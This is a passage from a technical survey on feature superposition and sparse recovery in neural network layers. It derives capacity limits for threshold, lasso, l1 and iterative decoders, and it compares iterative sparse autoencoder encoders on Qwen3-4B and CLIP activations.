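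A user who can tolerate some errors can go further. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* distinguishes exact recovery from almost full recovery, in which some error is nearly certain but the errors are few compared with the active features. A rough condition for the latter follows from the same tail estimate. False positives are few compared with $k$ if the cut-off is above $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(m/k)}$, and the readout detects most active features if the cut-off is below 1. Both are possible when

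$$d > 2k\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

This is only about 340 dimensions for $k = 20$. But in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, errors build up gradually well before the limit. With the best cut-off for each $k$, the expected number of errors per input is 0.3 for 20 active features, about 3 for 30 and about 9 for 40. The number of usable features therefore depends partly on how many errors later computation can tolerate.

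### Coherence and typical noise compared

*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) also states the coherence rule $k\mu < 1/2$ as a theorem, in the context of vector memories. The table compares the largest $k$ under this rule with the largest $k$ for typical inputs, using first-order formulas for all entries.

| Rule | $d = 1{,}000$, $m = 100{,}000$ | $d = 16{,}000$, $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ | $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $m = 100{,}000{,}000$ |
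|---|---|---|---|
| $k\mu < 1/2$, random dictionary | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| $k\mu < 1/2$, overlaps at the Welch bound | 15 | 63 | 502 |
| Typical input, cut-off at 1/2 | 10 | 144 | about 6,800 |
| Typical input, best cut-off | 19 | 219 | about 9,300 |

The limits in the coherence rows guarantee success on every active set, while those in the other two rows apply to most active sets in a random dictionary. If we use the bell curve instead of the first-order formulas, the limits of 10 and 19 in the smallest layer correspond to error-free readings on about 97% and 83% of inputs.

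In the smallest layer, with 15 features active, a random dictionary gives about two false positives per input at a cut-off of 1/2. An ideal packing, with overlaps at the Welch bound, would give none, because fifteen overlaps of at most 0.0315 cannot add up to 1/2.

This advantage disappears as the layer grows, because the limit on active features is about $\sqrt{d}/2$ for an ideal packing and about $d/(8\ln m)$ for typical inputs at the same cut-off. The two limits are equal at $d = 16(\ln m)^2$, which is about 2,100 dimensions for 100,000 features and 3,100 for a million. Above that size, a random dictionary handles more active features on typical inputs than an ideal packing can guarantee for all inputs. An ideal packing also isn't available for any of the three combinations of $m$ and $d$.

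### How many features fit

The same formulas also give the largest $m$ for a given $k$. Take 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features. For random directions, the coherence rule becomes

$$m < e^{d/16k^2} = e^{0.625} \approx 1.9$$

It cannot certify even two features, although the layer could hold 1,000 features at right angles without any interference. For typical inputs and a cut-off at 1/2, the limit is

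$$m \approx e^{d/8k} = e^{12.5} \approx 270{,}000$$

With the best cut-off, the sharp-threshold formula gives about 25 trillion features. This is not a forecast for real layers, because small departures from random directions or bell-shaped noise could change the figure a great deal.

Li and colleagues state the effect of the cut-off as a power law. When $d$ is much larger than $k\ln k$, the limit on $\ln m$ is about $d/(8k)$ with the cut-off at 1/2 and $d/(2k)$ with the best cut-off, so using 1/2 reduces the possible number of features to about the fourth root of what the best cut-off allows. The effect is smaller at $k = 10$ in 1,000 dimensions, where the best cut-off raises the limit on $\ln m$ from 12.5 to about 31 instead of 50. This is because a higher cut-off leaves less room for the noise on active features.

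The number of dimensions needed depends much more on how many features are active than on how many are stored. Doubling $k$ from 10 to 20 lowers the limit on $m$ from 270,000 to about 540 with a cut-off at 1/2, and from 25 trillion to about 44,000 with the best cut-off. Doubling the number of stored features from 100,000 to 200,000, at $k = 20$ and a cut-off of 1/2, raises the required number of dimensions by only 6%.

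### A guarantee for finite layers

The sharp thresholds describe a limit in which $k$ and $m/k$ grow. Vompa proves a weaker condition with explicit constants that holds at any size. If there is no noise apart from interference, all $m$ readouts are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The assumptions are those of Vompa's tail bound for a single readout, and the probability is over the random dictionary and the feature values.

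The proof starts from that tail bound, which is $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2s}$ for $s$ interfering features and belongs to a type named after Wassily Hoeffding. Vompa then adds it over all the readouts. For an active set of exactly $k$ features, with $k$ at least 2, the chance of any error is at most

$$2(m-k)\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k} + 2k\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2(k-1)} \leq 2m\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives the theorem. Adding the probabilities this way is called a union bound. It does not require the readouts to be independent, and it introduces the logarithm of $m$.

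If every active value is at least $x_{\min}$, the theorem guarantees a working cut-off whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $x_{\min}/2$. For active values of 1, $\varepsilon$ can be just under 1/2, and the condition becomes $d \geq 8k\ln(2m/\delta)$. With $\delta$ at 1%, this condition allows up to 7 active features in the example layer, only two fewer than the bell-curve estimate of 9 for the same cut-off and failure rate. For $k = 20$, the condition would require about 2,700 dimensions.

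When the activation contains external noise, the theorem reserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the tolerance for it and leaves $1-\alpha$ for interference. This multiplies the required number of dimensions by $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 4 if the tolerance is split equally. For a given reserve, the amount of noise allowed falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln m}$, where $m$ is the number of features, because the noise also has to stay small in all $m$ readouts.

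The bell-curve estimate that Vompa checked by simulation is sharper than the Hoeffding-type bound but still uses the union bound. The simulations covered $k$ from 2 to 24, four values of $m$ from 512 to 4,096, four values of $d$ from 64 to 512, and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. All active features had the value 1, and there was no external noise.

The estimate fits only when failures are rare. Two settings in this range illustrate why, both with 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and a tolerance of 1/2. With 6 active features, the bell curve gives 0.016 expected errors per input. Almost every failed input then has just one error, so the expected number of errors nearly equals the chance of failure. With 10 active features, the bell curve gives about 1.4 expected errors, which cannot be a probability. If the errors were independent, about 75% of inputs would fail, many of them with several errors.

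The exception is $k = 2$ with equal feature values, where both active readouts have the same error, so the union bound counts it twice even when failures are rare. The example layer's $m$ and $d$ are both outside the simulated range.

### Weak features and external noise

The calculations so far mostly give every active feature the value 1. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, allow unequal values and external noise. They analyse a decoder that projects the activation onto every direction and selects the $k$ features with the largest projections in absolute value. It needs to know $k$ but not the best cut-off. In the limit of large $k$, with at most half of all features active, it finds the exact active set if

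$$d > \frac{8}{\text{MAR}} \cdot \frac{1+\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}}\; k\ln(m-k)$$

with a small margin. SNR is the ratio of the signal's energy to the noise's energy. MAR, the minimum-to-average ratio, is the smallest squared active value divided by the average squared active value.

The factor 1/MAR follows from the energy form of the noise law. The largest interference on an absent feature is about $\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the root of the summed squared values. Keeping it below half of the weakest active value $x_{\min}$ requires $d > 8(\lVert x\rVert^2/x_{\min}^2)\ln m$, and $\lVert x\rVert^2/x_{\min}^2$ equals $k/\text{MAR}$. If one of the twenty active features in the example had the value 0.5 instead of 1, the number of dimensions needed for exact recovery would rise from about 1,840 to about 7,100, even though the other nineteen would be as easy to read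 as before.

External noise as strong as the signal doubles the requirement. Without external noise, the requirement for equal values is still $8k\ln(m-k)$, because the features interfere with each other.

Selecting the $k$ largest readouts succeeds exactly when the weakest active feature has a larger readout than every absent one. This is also exactly when some cut-off works for that input, so the sharper formula of Li and colleagues should apply to this decoder too, for equal values and no external noise. The formula never exceeds $8k\ln(m-k)$ when at most half of the features are active, and it is close to that value when $\ln k$ is nearly as large as $\ln m$. Fletcher and colleagues use a constant that covers all these cases.

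Simulations of the decoder used 100 features, up to 20 of them active, and 25 to 1,000 dimensions, with 1,000 trials for each setting. The formula matched the settings at which the success rate fell below about 99.5%, so at this size it marks the limit of reliable decoding rather than the midpoint of the transition from success to failure.

### The capacity of a vector memory

The sequence memory that Frady and colleagues analysed needs no cut-off, because it picks the symbol with the highest readout from a vocabulary of $m$. With $s = \sqrt{d/k}$ for the signal-to-noise ratio, the probability of a correct choice is

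$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(z+s)\big]^{m-1}\,dz$$

where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $y$. The integral averages over the noise on the correct symbol, and the power is the chance that all the competitors stay below it.

For a small error probability $\varepsilon$, Frady and colleagues approximate the requirement as

$$\frac{d}{k} = 4\big[\ln(m-1) - \ln(2\varepsilon)\big]$$

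The factor is 4, rather than 8 as with a cut-off at 1/2, because the decision depends on the difference between two readouts. This difference has mean 1 and twice the variance of a single readout. To cause an error, noise must lower the difference by 1, whereas with the cut-off it only has to shift a readout by 1/2. The larger distance reduces the probability of error more than the doubled variance increases it.

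The approximation overestimates the error rate. For 20 symbols from a vocabulary of 100,000 in 1,000 dimensions, it gives 19% per symbol, while evaluating the integral gives about 0.5%. Those 20 symbols carry 332 bits, or about a third of a bit per dimension. Twenty active features in the same layer carry only 271 bits, because a set of active features has no order.

A memory can convey the most total information at a load too high for reliable retrieval of individual symbols. With a vocabulary of 27 symbols (the letters and a space), Frady and colleagues found a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, rising to over 0.5 bits for large vocabularies. Plate's earlier approximation gave about 0.11 for the small vocabulary because it is accurate only when nearly every symbol is retrieved correctly. By the integral, the maximum for 27 symbols occurs at about 170 stored symbols per 1,000 neurons,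 when roughly a third of the retrieved symbols are wrong.

These capacities assume that the memory keeps the full sum of its vectors. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) considers memories that store only the sign of each entry, 1 or $-1$. If the memory adds all the vectors before taking signs, the number of dimensions needed to test whether an item is present grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. If it takes signs after each addition, the expected similarity to the first item halves at every step. After 20 items, that similarity is about a millionth of its original value, and a reliable test could need on the order of $4^{20}$, or a trillion, dimensions.

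## What thresholds and sparse decoders change

The term "nonlinear readout" covers two different procedures. A threshold readout projects the activation onto each feature's direction and applies a simple function, such as a cut-off, to each result separately. A sparse decoder estimates all the active features together and subtracts the interference they cause. A cut-off removes nearly all the small errors that interference produces on ordinary inputs, but a guarantee for every active set still requires nearly $k^2$ dimensions. A sparse decoder needs about $k$ times a logarithm dimensions for the same guarantee.

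### Small errors in many readouts

In the example layer, each projection is accurate to about 0.14, so its mean squared error is $k/d = 0.02$. Over all $m$ features, the squared errors add up to about

$$\frac{mk}{d} = \frac{100{,}000 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 2{,}000$$

The squares of the true feature values sum to only 20, so a decoder that always output 0 for every feature would have a squared error of 20, one hundredth of projection's error.

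Almost all of the 2,000 comes from the 99,980 absent features. Other linear probes that read their own features at full strength do little better. Borobia and colleagues proved a lower bound on squared overlaps for such probes, which implies a total of at least 1,980 here.

A linear readout can lower its total error by shrinking its answers, and Shi and colleagues give the limit. Any linear readout turns the $m$ true values into $m$ estimates through a matrix of rank at most $d$, because everything passes through the $d$-dimensional activation. A perfect readout would need this matrix to be the identity. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the total squared error is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squared differences between the matrix and the identity. For a matrix of rank $d$, that sum is at least $m-d$. The total variance is $m\sigma^2$, so the average share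 of variance that a linear readout explains is at most

$$1 - \frac{m-d}{m} = \frac{d}{m}$$

This limit is 1% in the example. Tight frames reach it if we multiply every projection by $d/m$ and correct for the mean. An active feature then raises its own readout by about 0.01 instead of 1, but rescaling doesn't change how easy it is to tell present features from absent ones. A linear probe can therefore explain only 1% of a feature's variance even when a threshold on the same probe identifies the feature almost without error. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn against taking a low linear-probe score as evidence that a feature is absent.

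A readout that outputs 1 when a projection exceeds 0.67 and 0 otherwise makes about 0.28 errors per input. Each error has a squared error of 1, so the total squared error falls from 2,000 to about 0.28. Lowering the threshold to 1/2 produces about 20 false positives, which raises the total to about 20, the same as outputting 0 every time.

A hard cut-off of this kind works only if the value of an active feature is known. Neural networks more often use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we subtract 1/2 from each projection, apply a ReLU and double the result, the total squared error in the example is about 1.7. Absent features contribute only 0.2 of this, because few of their projections exceed 1/2, and those that do exceed it by very little. The other 1.5 comes from the active features, because the doubling amplifies their noise.

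The doubling needs no extra step in the network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that multiplying all feature directions by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the bias by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, because the projection and the ReLU both scale proportionally.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues give an example where the difference is easy to calculate. Two features share a single dimension, with directions $1$ and $-1$, so the activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other.

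A ReLU readout takes the positive part of $h$ as its estimate of $x_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as its estimate of $x_2$. It is exact when neither feature or only one is active. When both are active, they cancel, and the readout reports both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, while the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the share of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

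This is 89% for $p = 0.1$ and 99% for $p = 0.01$, and it approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance for every $p$, because both features contribute equally to the variance of $h$ and a linear function of $h$ cannot separate their contributions. Half is also the limit $d/m$ for two features in one dimension. The linear readout has a smaller squared error than the threshold readout only when $p$ is above 1/3.

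The ReLU relies on the features never being negative. If $x_2$ could be $-1$, it would produce the same activation as $x_1 = 1$. No decoder can recover two features that cancel, because the activation is then the same as for an empty input.

### What a cut-off cannot repair

A cut-off can correct a reading of 0.3 for an absent feature, but not a reading of 2.4, which an adversary can produce in the example layer by choosing which 20 features are active. Garg and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, correct classification on every active set of size up to $k$ still requires a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in $k$. This is the same order as their lower bound for linear readouts without a cut-off. Their proof allows any dictionary, any linear probes and a separate cut-off for each feature, with all feature values 0 or 1.

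The proof first rescales each probe so that its response to its own feature is 1, and multiplies the cut-off by the same factor, which leaves every decision unchanged. An empty input then gives a reading of 0 and the feature active alone gives a reading of 1, so the cut-off must be at least 0 and below 1.

If $d$ is too small, the rank and graph argument for linear readouts again finds a probe that responds strongly to at least $2k$ other features. Let "strongly" mean by more than $1/(k-1)$. If at least $k$ of these responses are positive, activating those $k$ features gives a reading above 1 although the probe's own feature is absent. Otherwise more than $k$ of the responses are negative. Activating $k-1$ of those features together with the probe's own feature then gives a reading below 0 although the feature is present. In both cases the cut-off gives the wrong answer. (Garg and colleagues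 use $1/k$ and write out only the positive case. The slightly larger value covers both and changes only the constant.)

A bias followed by an increasing activation function does no better, because it never reverses the order of two readings. If an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold on the function's output can classify both correctly.

### Subtracting the features already found

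To get around this limit, a decoder has to use more than one projection to decide about each feature. Suppose it already has an estimate $\hat{x}_j$ for every feature. It can subtract the contributions these estimates would make to the activation, which leaves a residual

$$r = h - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat{x}_j a_j$$

Projecting the residual on $a_i$ and adding back the old estimate gives a new reading:

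$$\hat{x}_i + \langle a_i, r \rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)\,\langle a_i, a_j \rangle$$

This has the same form as an ordinary readout, except that the interference comes from errors in the estimates instead of from the feature values, so it shrinks as the estimates improve.

Iterative hard thresholding repeats this step. After each update, it keeps the $k$ readings that are largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero. In the example, it starts with all estimates at zero, so the first readings are plain projections with noise of 0.14. Suppose the 20 largest belong to the 20 active features. Their errors have a total energy of $20 \times 0.019 = 0.38$, compared with 20 for the original values. In the next round, the noise is only about 0.02 for absent features and 0.03 for active ones. (The second figure is higher because the errors of active features depend on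 the same overlaps that the next reading uses.)

The procedure can also correct a wrong selection, whereas a cut-off would leave the same mistake in place. Suppose the first round misses one active feature and keeps an absent one with a reading of 0.7. The total energy of the errors is then about 1.9, so the noise in the next round is around 0.04. The missed feature now reads close to 1 and the wrongly selected one close to 0, so the decoder swaps them.

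Matching pursuit removes features one at a time. It finds the direction with the largest projection, subtracts that feature's estimated contribution and searches the residual for the next one. Orthogonal matching pursuit also uses least squares after each addition to re-estimate the contributions of all the features found so far.

Removing the largest feature first works especially well when values are very unequal. With 19 active features at value 1 and one at value 10, the noise on an absent feature is 0.34. The strong feature is easy to find, and its reading has an error of only about 0.14. Subtracting it lowers the noise on the remaining features to 0.14.

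Both methods can fail. If most of the features selected in the early rounds are wrong, subtracting them can add more error than it removes.

### Why the cost falls from k² to k

Garg and colleagues quote a classical result from compressed sensing that, with a random dictionary, $d$ of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough for $\ell_1$ minimisation to recover every list of feature values with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The same dictionary works for all active sets.

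The usual proof relies on restricted isometry. A dictionary has this property if, for every list $x$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, the squared length of $\sum_j x_j a_j$ is within a fixed percentage of $\lVert x \rVert^2$. If two different lists, each with $k$ active features, produced the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and produce an activation of zero. Restricted isometry rules this out, so the activation determines the list. Vompa cites Emmanuel Candès's theorem that $\ell_1$ minimisation finds this list whenever squared lengths change by less than $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%.

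For any $2k$ random directions chosen in advance, the chance that they distort some length too much falls like $e^{-cd}$, where $c$ is a constant, once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $k$. The example has about $10^{152}$ sets of 40 features, but the natural logarithm of this number is only 350. In general, the logarithm is of order $k\ln(m/k)$, so a constant multiple of $k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions is enough to make it unlikely that any set distorts a length too much.

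The same calculation for projection shows where the extra factor of $k$ comes from. For an active set chosen in advance, the chance that some absent feature has a reading above 1/2 is at most $m e^{-d/8k}$. The exponent is $d$ divided by a multiple of $k$, so the failure probability falls much more slowly as dimensions are added. To cover all $4 \times 10^{81}$ active sets of the example, whose number has a natural logarithm of 188, we need

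$$\frac{d}{8k} > 188 + \ln m \approx 199$$

or about 32,000 dimensions. This lies between the 23,000 and 74,000 derived earlier for a uniform guarantee with plain projection.

Vompa also cites a matching lower bound by Khanh Do Ba and colleagues for decoders that must tolerate small deviations from exact sparsity, so $k\log(m/k)$ is the best possible order for stable recovery.

### The constants for the lasso and ℓ1 minimisation

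An order of growth does not tell us whether a sparse decoder would help a layer with 1,000 dimensions. For the lasso, we can derive the constant from the noise law. The lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert h - \sum_j \hat{x}_j a_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\hat{x}_j|$$

Suppose the decoder has found the right active set with the right signs. At the minimum, the residual's projection on each active feature is exactly $\lambda$ times the sign of that feature's value, and its projection on each absent feature is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. Dividing the residual by $\lambda$ gives a vector $u$ whose projection is 1 or $-1$ on every active feature and between $-1$ and 1 on all the others.

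Because the active directions are nearly perpendicular, $u$ has a squared length of about $k$. A more careful calculation for Gaussian dictionaries gives $kd/(d-k)$. The direction of an absent feature is independent of $u$, so its reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/(d-k)}$. The largest of the $m-k$ absent readings stays below 1 if

$$d > k + 2k\ln(m-k)$$

Martin Wainwright proved in 2009 that the lasso has this sharp threshold for Gaussian dictionaries. The interference is almost the same as in plain projection, but it can now reach 1 instead of 1/2, which accounts for a factor of four. The higher limit is possible because the decoder adjusts the estimated values so that the active readings no longer vary and are all exactly 1 or $-1$.

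David Donoho and Jared Tanner found a still lower threshold on typical active sets for $\ell_1$ minimisation with an exact activation. It is approximately $d > 2k\ln(m/d)$ when $k$ is far below $d$ and $d$ is far below $m$. The table compares the first-order formulas for Gaussian dictionaries.

| Decoder, typical active set | Dimensions for $k = 20$ | Active features in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
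| Projection, cut-off at 1/2 | 1,840 | 10 |
| Projection, best cut-off | 1,050 | 19 |
| Lasso, exact active set | 480 | 41 |
| $\ell_1$ minimisation, exact activation | 240 | 108 |

For a uniform guarantee, which covers every active set at once, Donoho and Tanner's corresponding formula has $2e$ in place of 2. It gives about 560 dimensions for the example, although a first-order formula is only a rough guide with so few active features. By this estimate, the example layer has enough dimensions for a uniform guarantee with 20 active features, while plain projection would need at least 23,000.

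The lasso's advantage over the best cut-off depends on how $k$ compares with $m$. When $m = k^4$, the lasso needs about $8k\ln k$ dimensions, compared with $18k\ln k$ for the best cut-off. When $\ln k$ is negligible beside $\ln m$, both need about $2k\ln m$, because the readings of the few active features then vary little compared with the largest reading of an absent feature.

The lasso's advantage over projection with a cut-off is larger when the active values are unequal. The condition for the lasso depends only on the signs of the active values, so a weak feature needs no extra dimensions if there is no external noise and $\lambda$ is small enough. For projection with a cut-off, a single feature at half strength nearly quadrupled the number of dimensions required. External noise reduces the lasso's advantage because $\lambda$ can no longer be arbitrarily small.

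A network could make a similar adjustment when it writes the features. If it scaled the active features' contributions so that each read exactly 1 by projection, a later layer could use a cut-off just below 1 and would need no more dimensions than the lasso. Vompa uses gradient descent to find coefficients that maximise the gap between the lowest reading of an active feature and the highest reading of an absent one. On synthetic data, these outperform an ordinary linear readout. But the right coefficients depend on the whole active set, so an earlier layer would have to do the joint calculation instead of the decoder.

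### Iterative encoders on two trained models

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as sparse combinations of directions. In the common TopK version, the encoder applies one linear map and keeps the $k$ largest results, so it makes a single pass without subtracting interference. Vompa adds rounds of iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes and compares the resulting encoder with one based on matching pursuit.

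The tests on trained models used activations from layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B on short stories, and from layer 5 of the image encoder CLIP ViT-Base on photographs of pets. Each autoencoder could use 32 active features and had four times as many directions as the layer had dimensions. Vompa measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction explained, and how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. The figures are averages over three training runs.

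| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, single pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 8 rounds | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

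On CLIP, every iterative encoder reduced the added loss by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds of hard thresholding made no clear difference, and more rounds increased the loss, while matching pursuit reduced the added loss by more than half. Matching pursuit was the best method on both models, and its 32 steps took about as much computation as 16 rounds of hard thresholding.

Vompa attributes the difference to the sizes of the feature values. The language model's activations contain a few extremely large values, which matching pursuit can remove first, while the image encoder's values are more even. This explanation agrees with the example of one feature at value 10. But the study does not vary the distribution of values while holding the model fixed, and it covers only one layer of each model.

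The results also do not show directly that the iterative encoders found the right features, because nobody knows the true features of either model. On synthetic data with 1,024 known features in 128 dimensions, Vompa reports that learned refinement recovered active features better than a single pass did. On Qwen3-4B, variance explained was nearly constant even though added loss differed threefold, so variance explained can miss large differences in added loss.

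### Keeping noise from building up between layers

A network with many layers has to read features from one activation and write new ones into the next. Suppose a layer passed on all 100,000 projections unchanged and stored them along a new set of random directions. The squares of these values would sum to about 2,020, of which only 20 would be signal. The noise in the next layer's readouts would be $\sqrt{2{,}020/1{,}000} \approx 1.4$, larger than an active feature's value.

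With a cut-off at 0.67 and outputs of 0 or 1, the next layer again receives about 20 active features at value 1, so its noise stays at 0.14. Digital circuits likewise prevent small disturbances from accumulating by restoring each signal to a standard voltage.

A single ReLU per feature is not enough for this. The version with a bias of $-1/2$ and a doubled output clears most of the noise from absent features, but it leaves active features with noise of about 0.28. If the next layer does the same, that noise grows to about 0.62. A stable network needs a function that is flat near 1 as well as near 0. The difference of two ReLUs provides one:

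$$10\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.62) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.72)\big]$$

This equals 0 for readings $z$ below 0.62 and 1 for readings above 0.72.

When noise pushes a readout across the threshold, the error remains. A false positive becomes an active feature at full strength, and a missed feature is lost. At 0.28 errors per layer, a network that only copied the example's features through ten layers would accumulate about three errors per input. With 10 active features instead of 20, it would accumulate hardly any.

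Two 2024 papers, one by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues and one by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, developed this idea into general constructions, both of which Shi and colleagues describe. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, using a piecewise-linear rounding function. For a circuit with $n$ Boolean values per layer, at most $k$ of them active, their network needs a width of order $n^{2/3}k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and twice the circuit's depth. It works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

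Adler and Shavit's layers apply a cut-off at 1/2 to recover their Boolean outputs exactly, then encode them again, so errors don't accumulate at any depth. When at most two features are active, a layer with width of order $\sqrt{n}\log n$ can compute $n$ chosen pairwise conjunctions.

Neither construction would save any width for the running example. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $k = 20$, $n^{2/3}k^2$ is about 860,000, which is more than one neuron per feature. Even ignoring the logarithms, it falls below $n$ only when $k$ is at most 6. Extending Adler and Shavit's construction to larger active sets multiplies the width by a factor that includes $k2^k$, which is about 21 million for $k = 20$.

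Li and colleagues have since worked out sharp constants for a single layer of this kind, with a Gaussian dictionary and random active sets. For all pairwise conjunctions to be correct on a typical input, with the best shared cut-off, their first-order condition is

$$d > k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

This gives about 2,950 dimensions for the example, compared with 1,050 for reading the features themselves. A conjunction has to distinguish one active input from two, and noise on both the active input and the absent one affects the result.

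The next layer may be unable to store all the outputs, even if they are correct. Twenty active features form 190 pairs, so a layer that kept every conjunction as a separate feature would have 190 active features. In 1,000 dimensions, this would raise the readout noise from 0.14 to 0.44. Hänni and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that at most $k$ values be active at every stage of the circuit.

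There is some evidence that trained networks learn related mechanisms. In one of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which computes the absolute values of features with fewer neurons than features, some neurons excite the wrong output. As Shi and colleagues recount, other neurons then inhibit that output enough to make it negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. Other researchers have trained small networks that share neurons in ways that resemble the theoretical constructions. The closest match is to a sparse code like that of Hänni and colleagues. But that network has a single hidden layer and no correction layers, so it does not test whether training finds a way to remove noise repeatedly.

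## When rare collisions still decide the outcome

The estimate $\sqrt{k/d}$ describes a sum of many small contributions with unrelated signs. A collision occurs when overlap with only a few active features makes a readout wrong. Collisions can cause most of a feature's errors even when they are too rare to change the average noise level.

### Two nearly parallel directions

Suppose the directions of features A and B overlap by 0.6. On an input that contains A but not B, the readout of B is 0.6 before any other interference, so a cut-off at 1/2 gives a false detection of B. In the example layer, A and B are each active on only one input in 5,000. This mistake therefore leaves B's readout correct on 99.98% of inputs, the same accuracy as a detector that never reported B, but about half of the detections of B are false.

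An error rate therefore has to be compared with the feature's own frequency. The noise level does not reveal these rare collisions, because the large overlap adds only $0.0002 \times 0.6^2 = 0.00007$ to a variance of 0.02.

To include the other active features, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and $p_{j \setminus i}$ the share that contain feature $j$ without feature $i$. If feature $j$ has the value $v_j$ when active, it causes about

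$$R_{ij} = \frac{p_{j \setminus i}}{p_i}\; Q\!\left(\frac{\theta - v_j g_{ij}}{\sigma}\right)$$

false detections of feature $i$ for each true occurrence. Here $\theta$ is the cut-off, $g_{ij}$ the overlap, $\sigma$ the noise from the remaining active features, and $Q(z)$ the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds $z$. Ordinary noise causes about $Q(\theta/\sigma)/p_i$. The table gives these rates for feature B.

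| Cut-off | False detections per occurrence, ordinary noise | False detections per occurrence, caused by A | Misses per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.0001 |
| 0.67 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.00004 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Raising the cut-off to 0.67, the best value for the layer as a whole, almost eliminates errors from ordinary noise, but A still causes nearly a quarter of B's detections. A cut-off of 0.8 works better for this pair, although the readout then misses 7% of B's occurrences.

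Unequal frequencies make the problem much worse. If A occurs on one input in 100 and B on one in 100,000, a cut-off of 0.8 gives about 73 false detections of B for every time B occurs, even though the noise in B's readout rises only from 0.14 to 0.15.

A different probe can help if the layer has enough dimensions. The probe $(a_B - 0.6\,a_A)/0.64$ responds to B with strength 1 and does not respond to A. It is 1.25 times as long as B's direction, so it picks up 1.25 times as much noise from everything else. With 1,000 dimensions, this extra noise cancels most of the benefit, and total errors fall only from about 15 to 12 per 100 occurrences. With 4,000 dimensions, plain projection makes about one error in 270 occurrences, and the adjusted probe makes fewer than one in a million.

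A random dictionary of this size would practically never contain such a pair, since its largest overlap is about 0.2. Training can produce large overlaps, but their size alone predicts the damage poorly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer whose 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only do harm. However, its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from the same token, because other parts of the model outweigh it. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats.

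### One strong feature

A large value can cause as much interference as a large overlap. If a feature has the value 10 and overlaps an absent feature by 0.1, it adds 1.0 to that feature's readout, as much as a true signal. In the random dictionary, about 78 features overlap any given feature by more than 0.1. Whenever the strong feature is active, the readouts of nearly all 78 exceed a cut-off of 0.67.

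Many features with smaller overlaps also cross the threshold. When 19 features have value 1 and one has value 10, the noise is 0.34 and about 2,600 absent features read above 0.67, compared with an average of 0.11 on an ordinary input. Even if only one input in 5,000 is like this, these inputs produce more than four fifths of all false positives.

A higher cut-off cannot solve this, because making false positives as rare as before would require a cut-off of about 1.6, which nearly all the features at value 1 would fail to reach. Matching pursuit avoids the problem by subtracting the strong feature first. The few extremely large values that Vompa found in Qwen3-4B suggest that such cases arise in practice.

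### Features that occur together

If features do not occur independently, the variance of the interference on feature $i$ has a second term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(I_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + \sum_{j \neq l} g_{ij}\,g_{il}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_l)$$

where $j$ and $l$ run over the features other than $i$. Two features that tend to occur together increase the variance if their overlaps with feature $i$ have the same sign, and reduce it if the signs are opposite.

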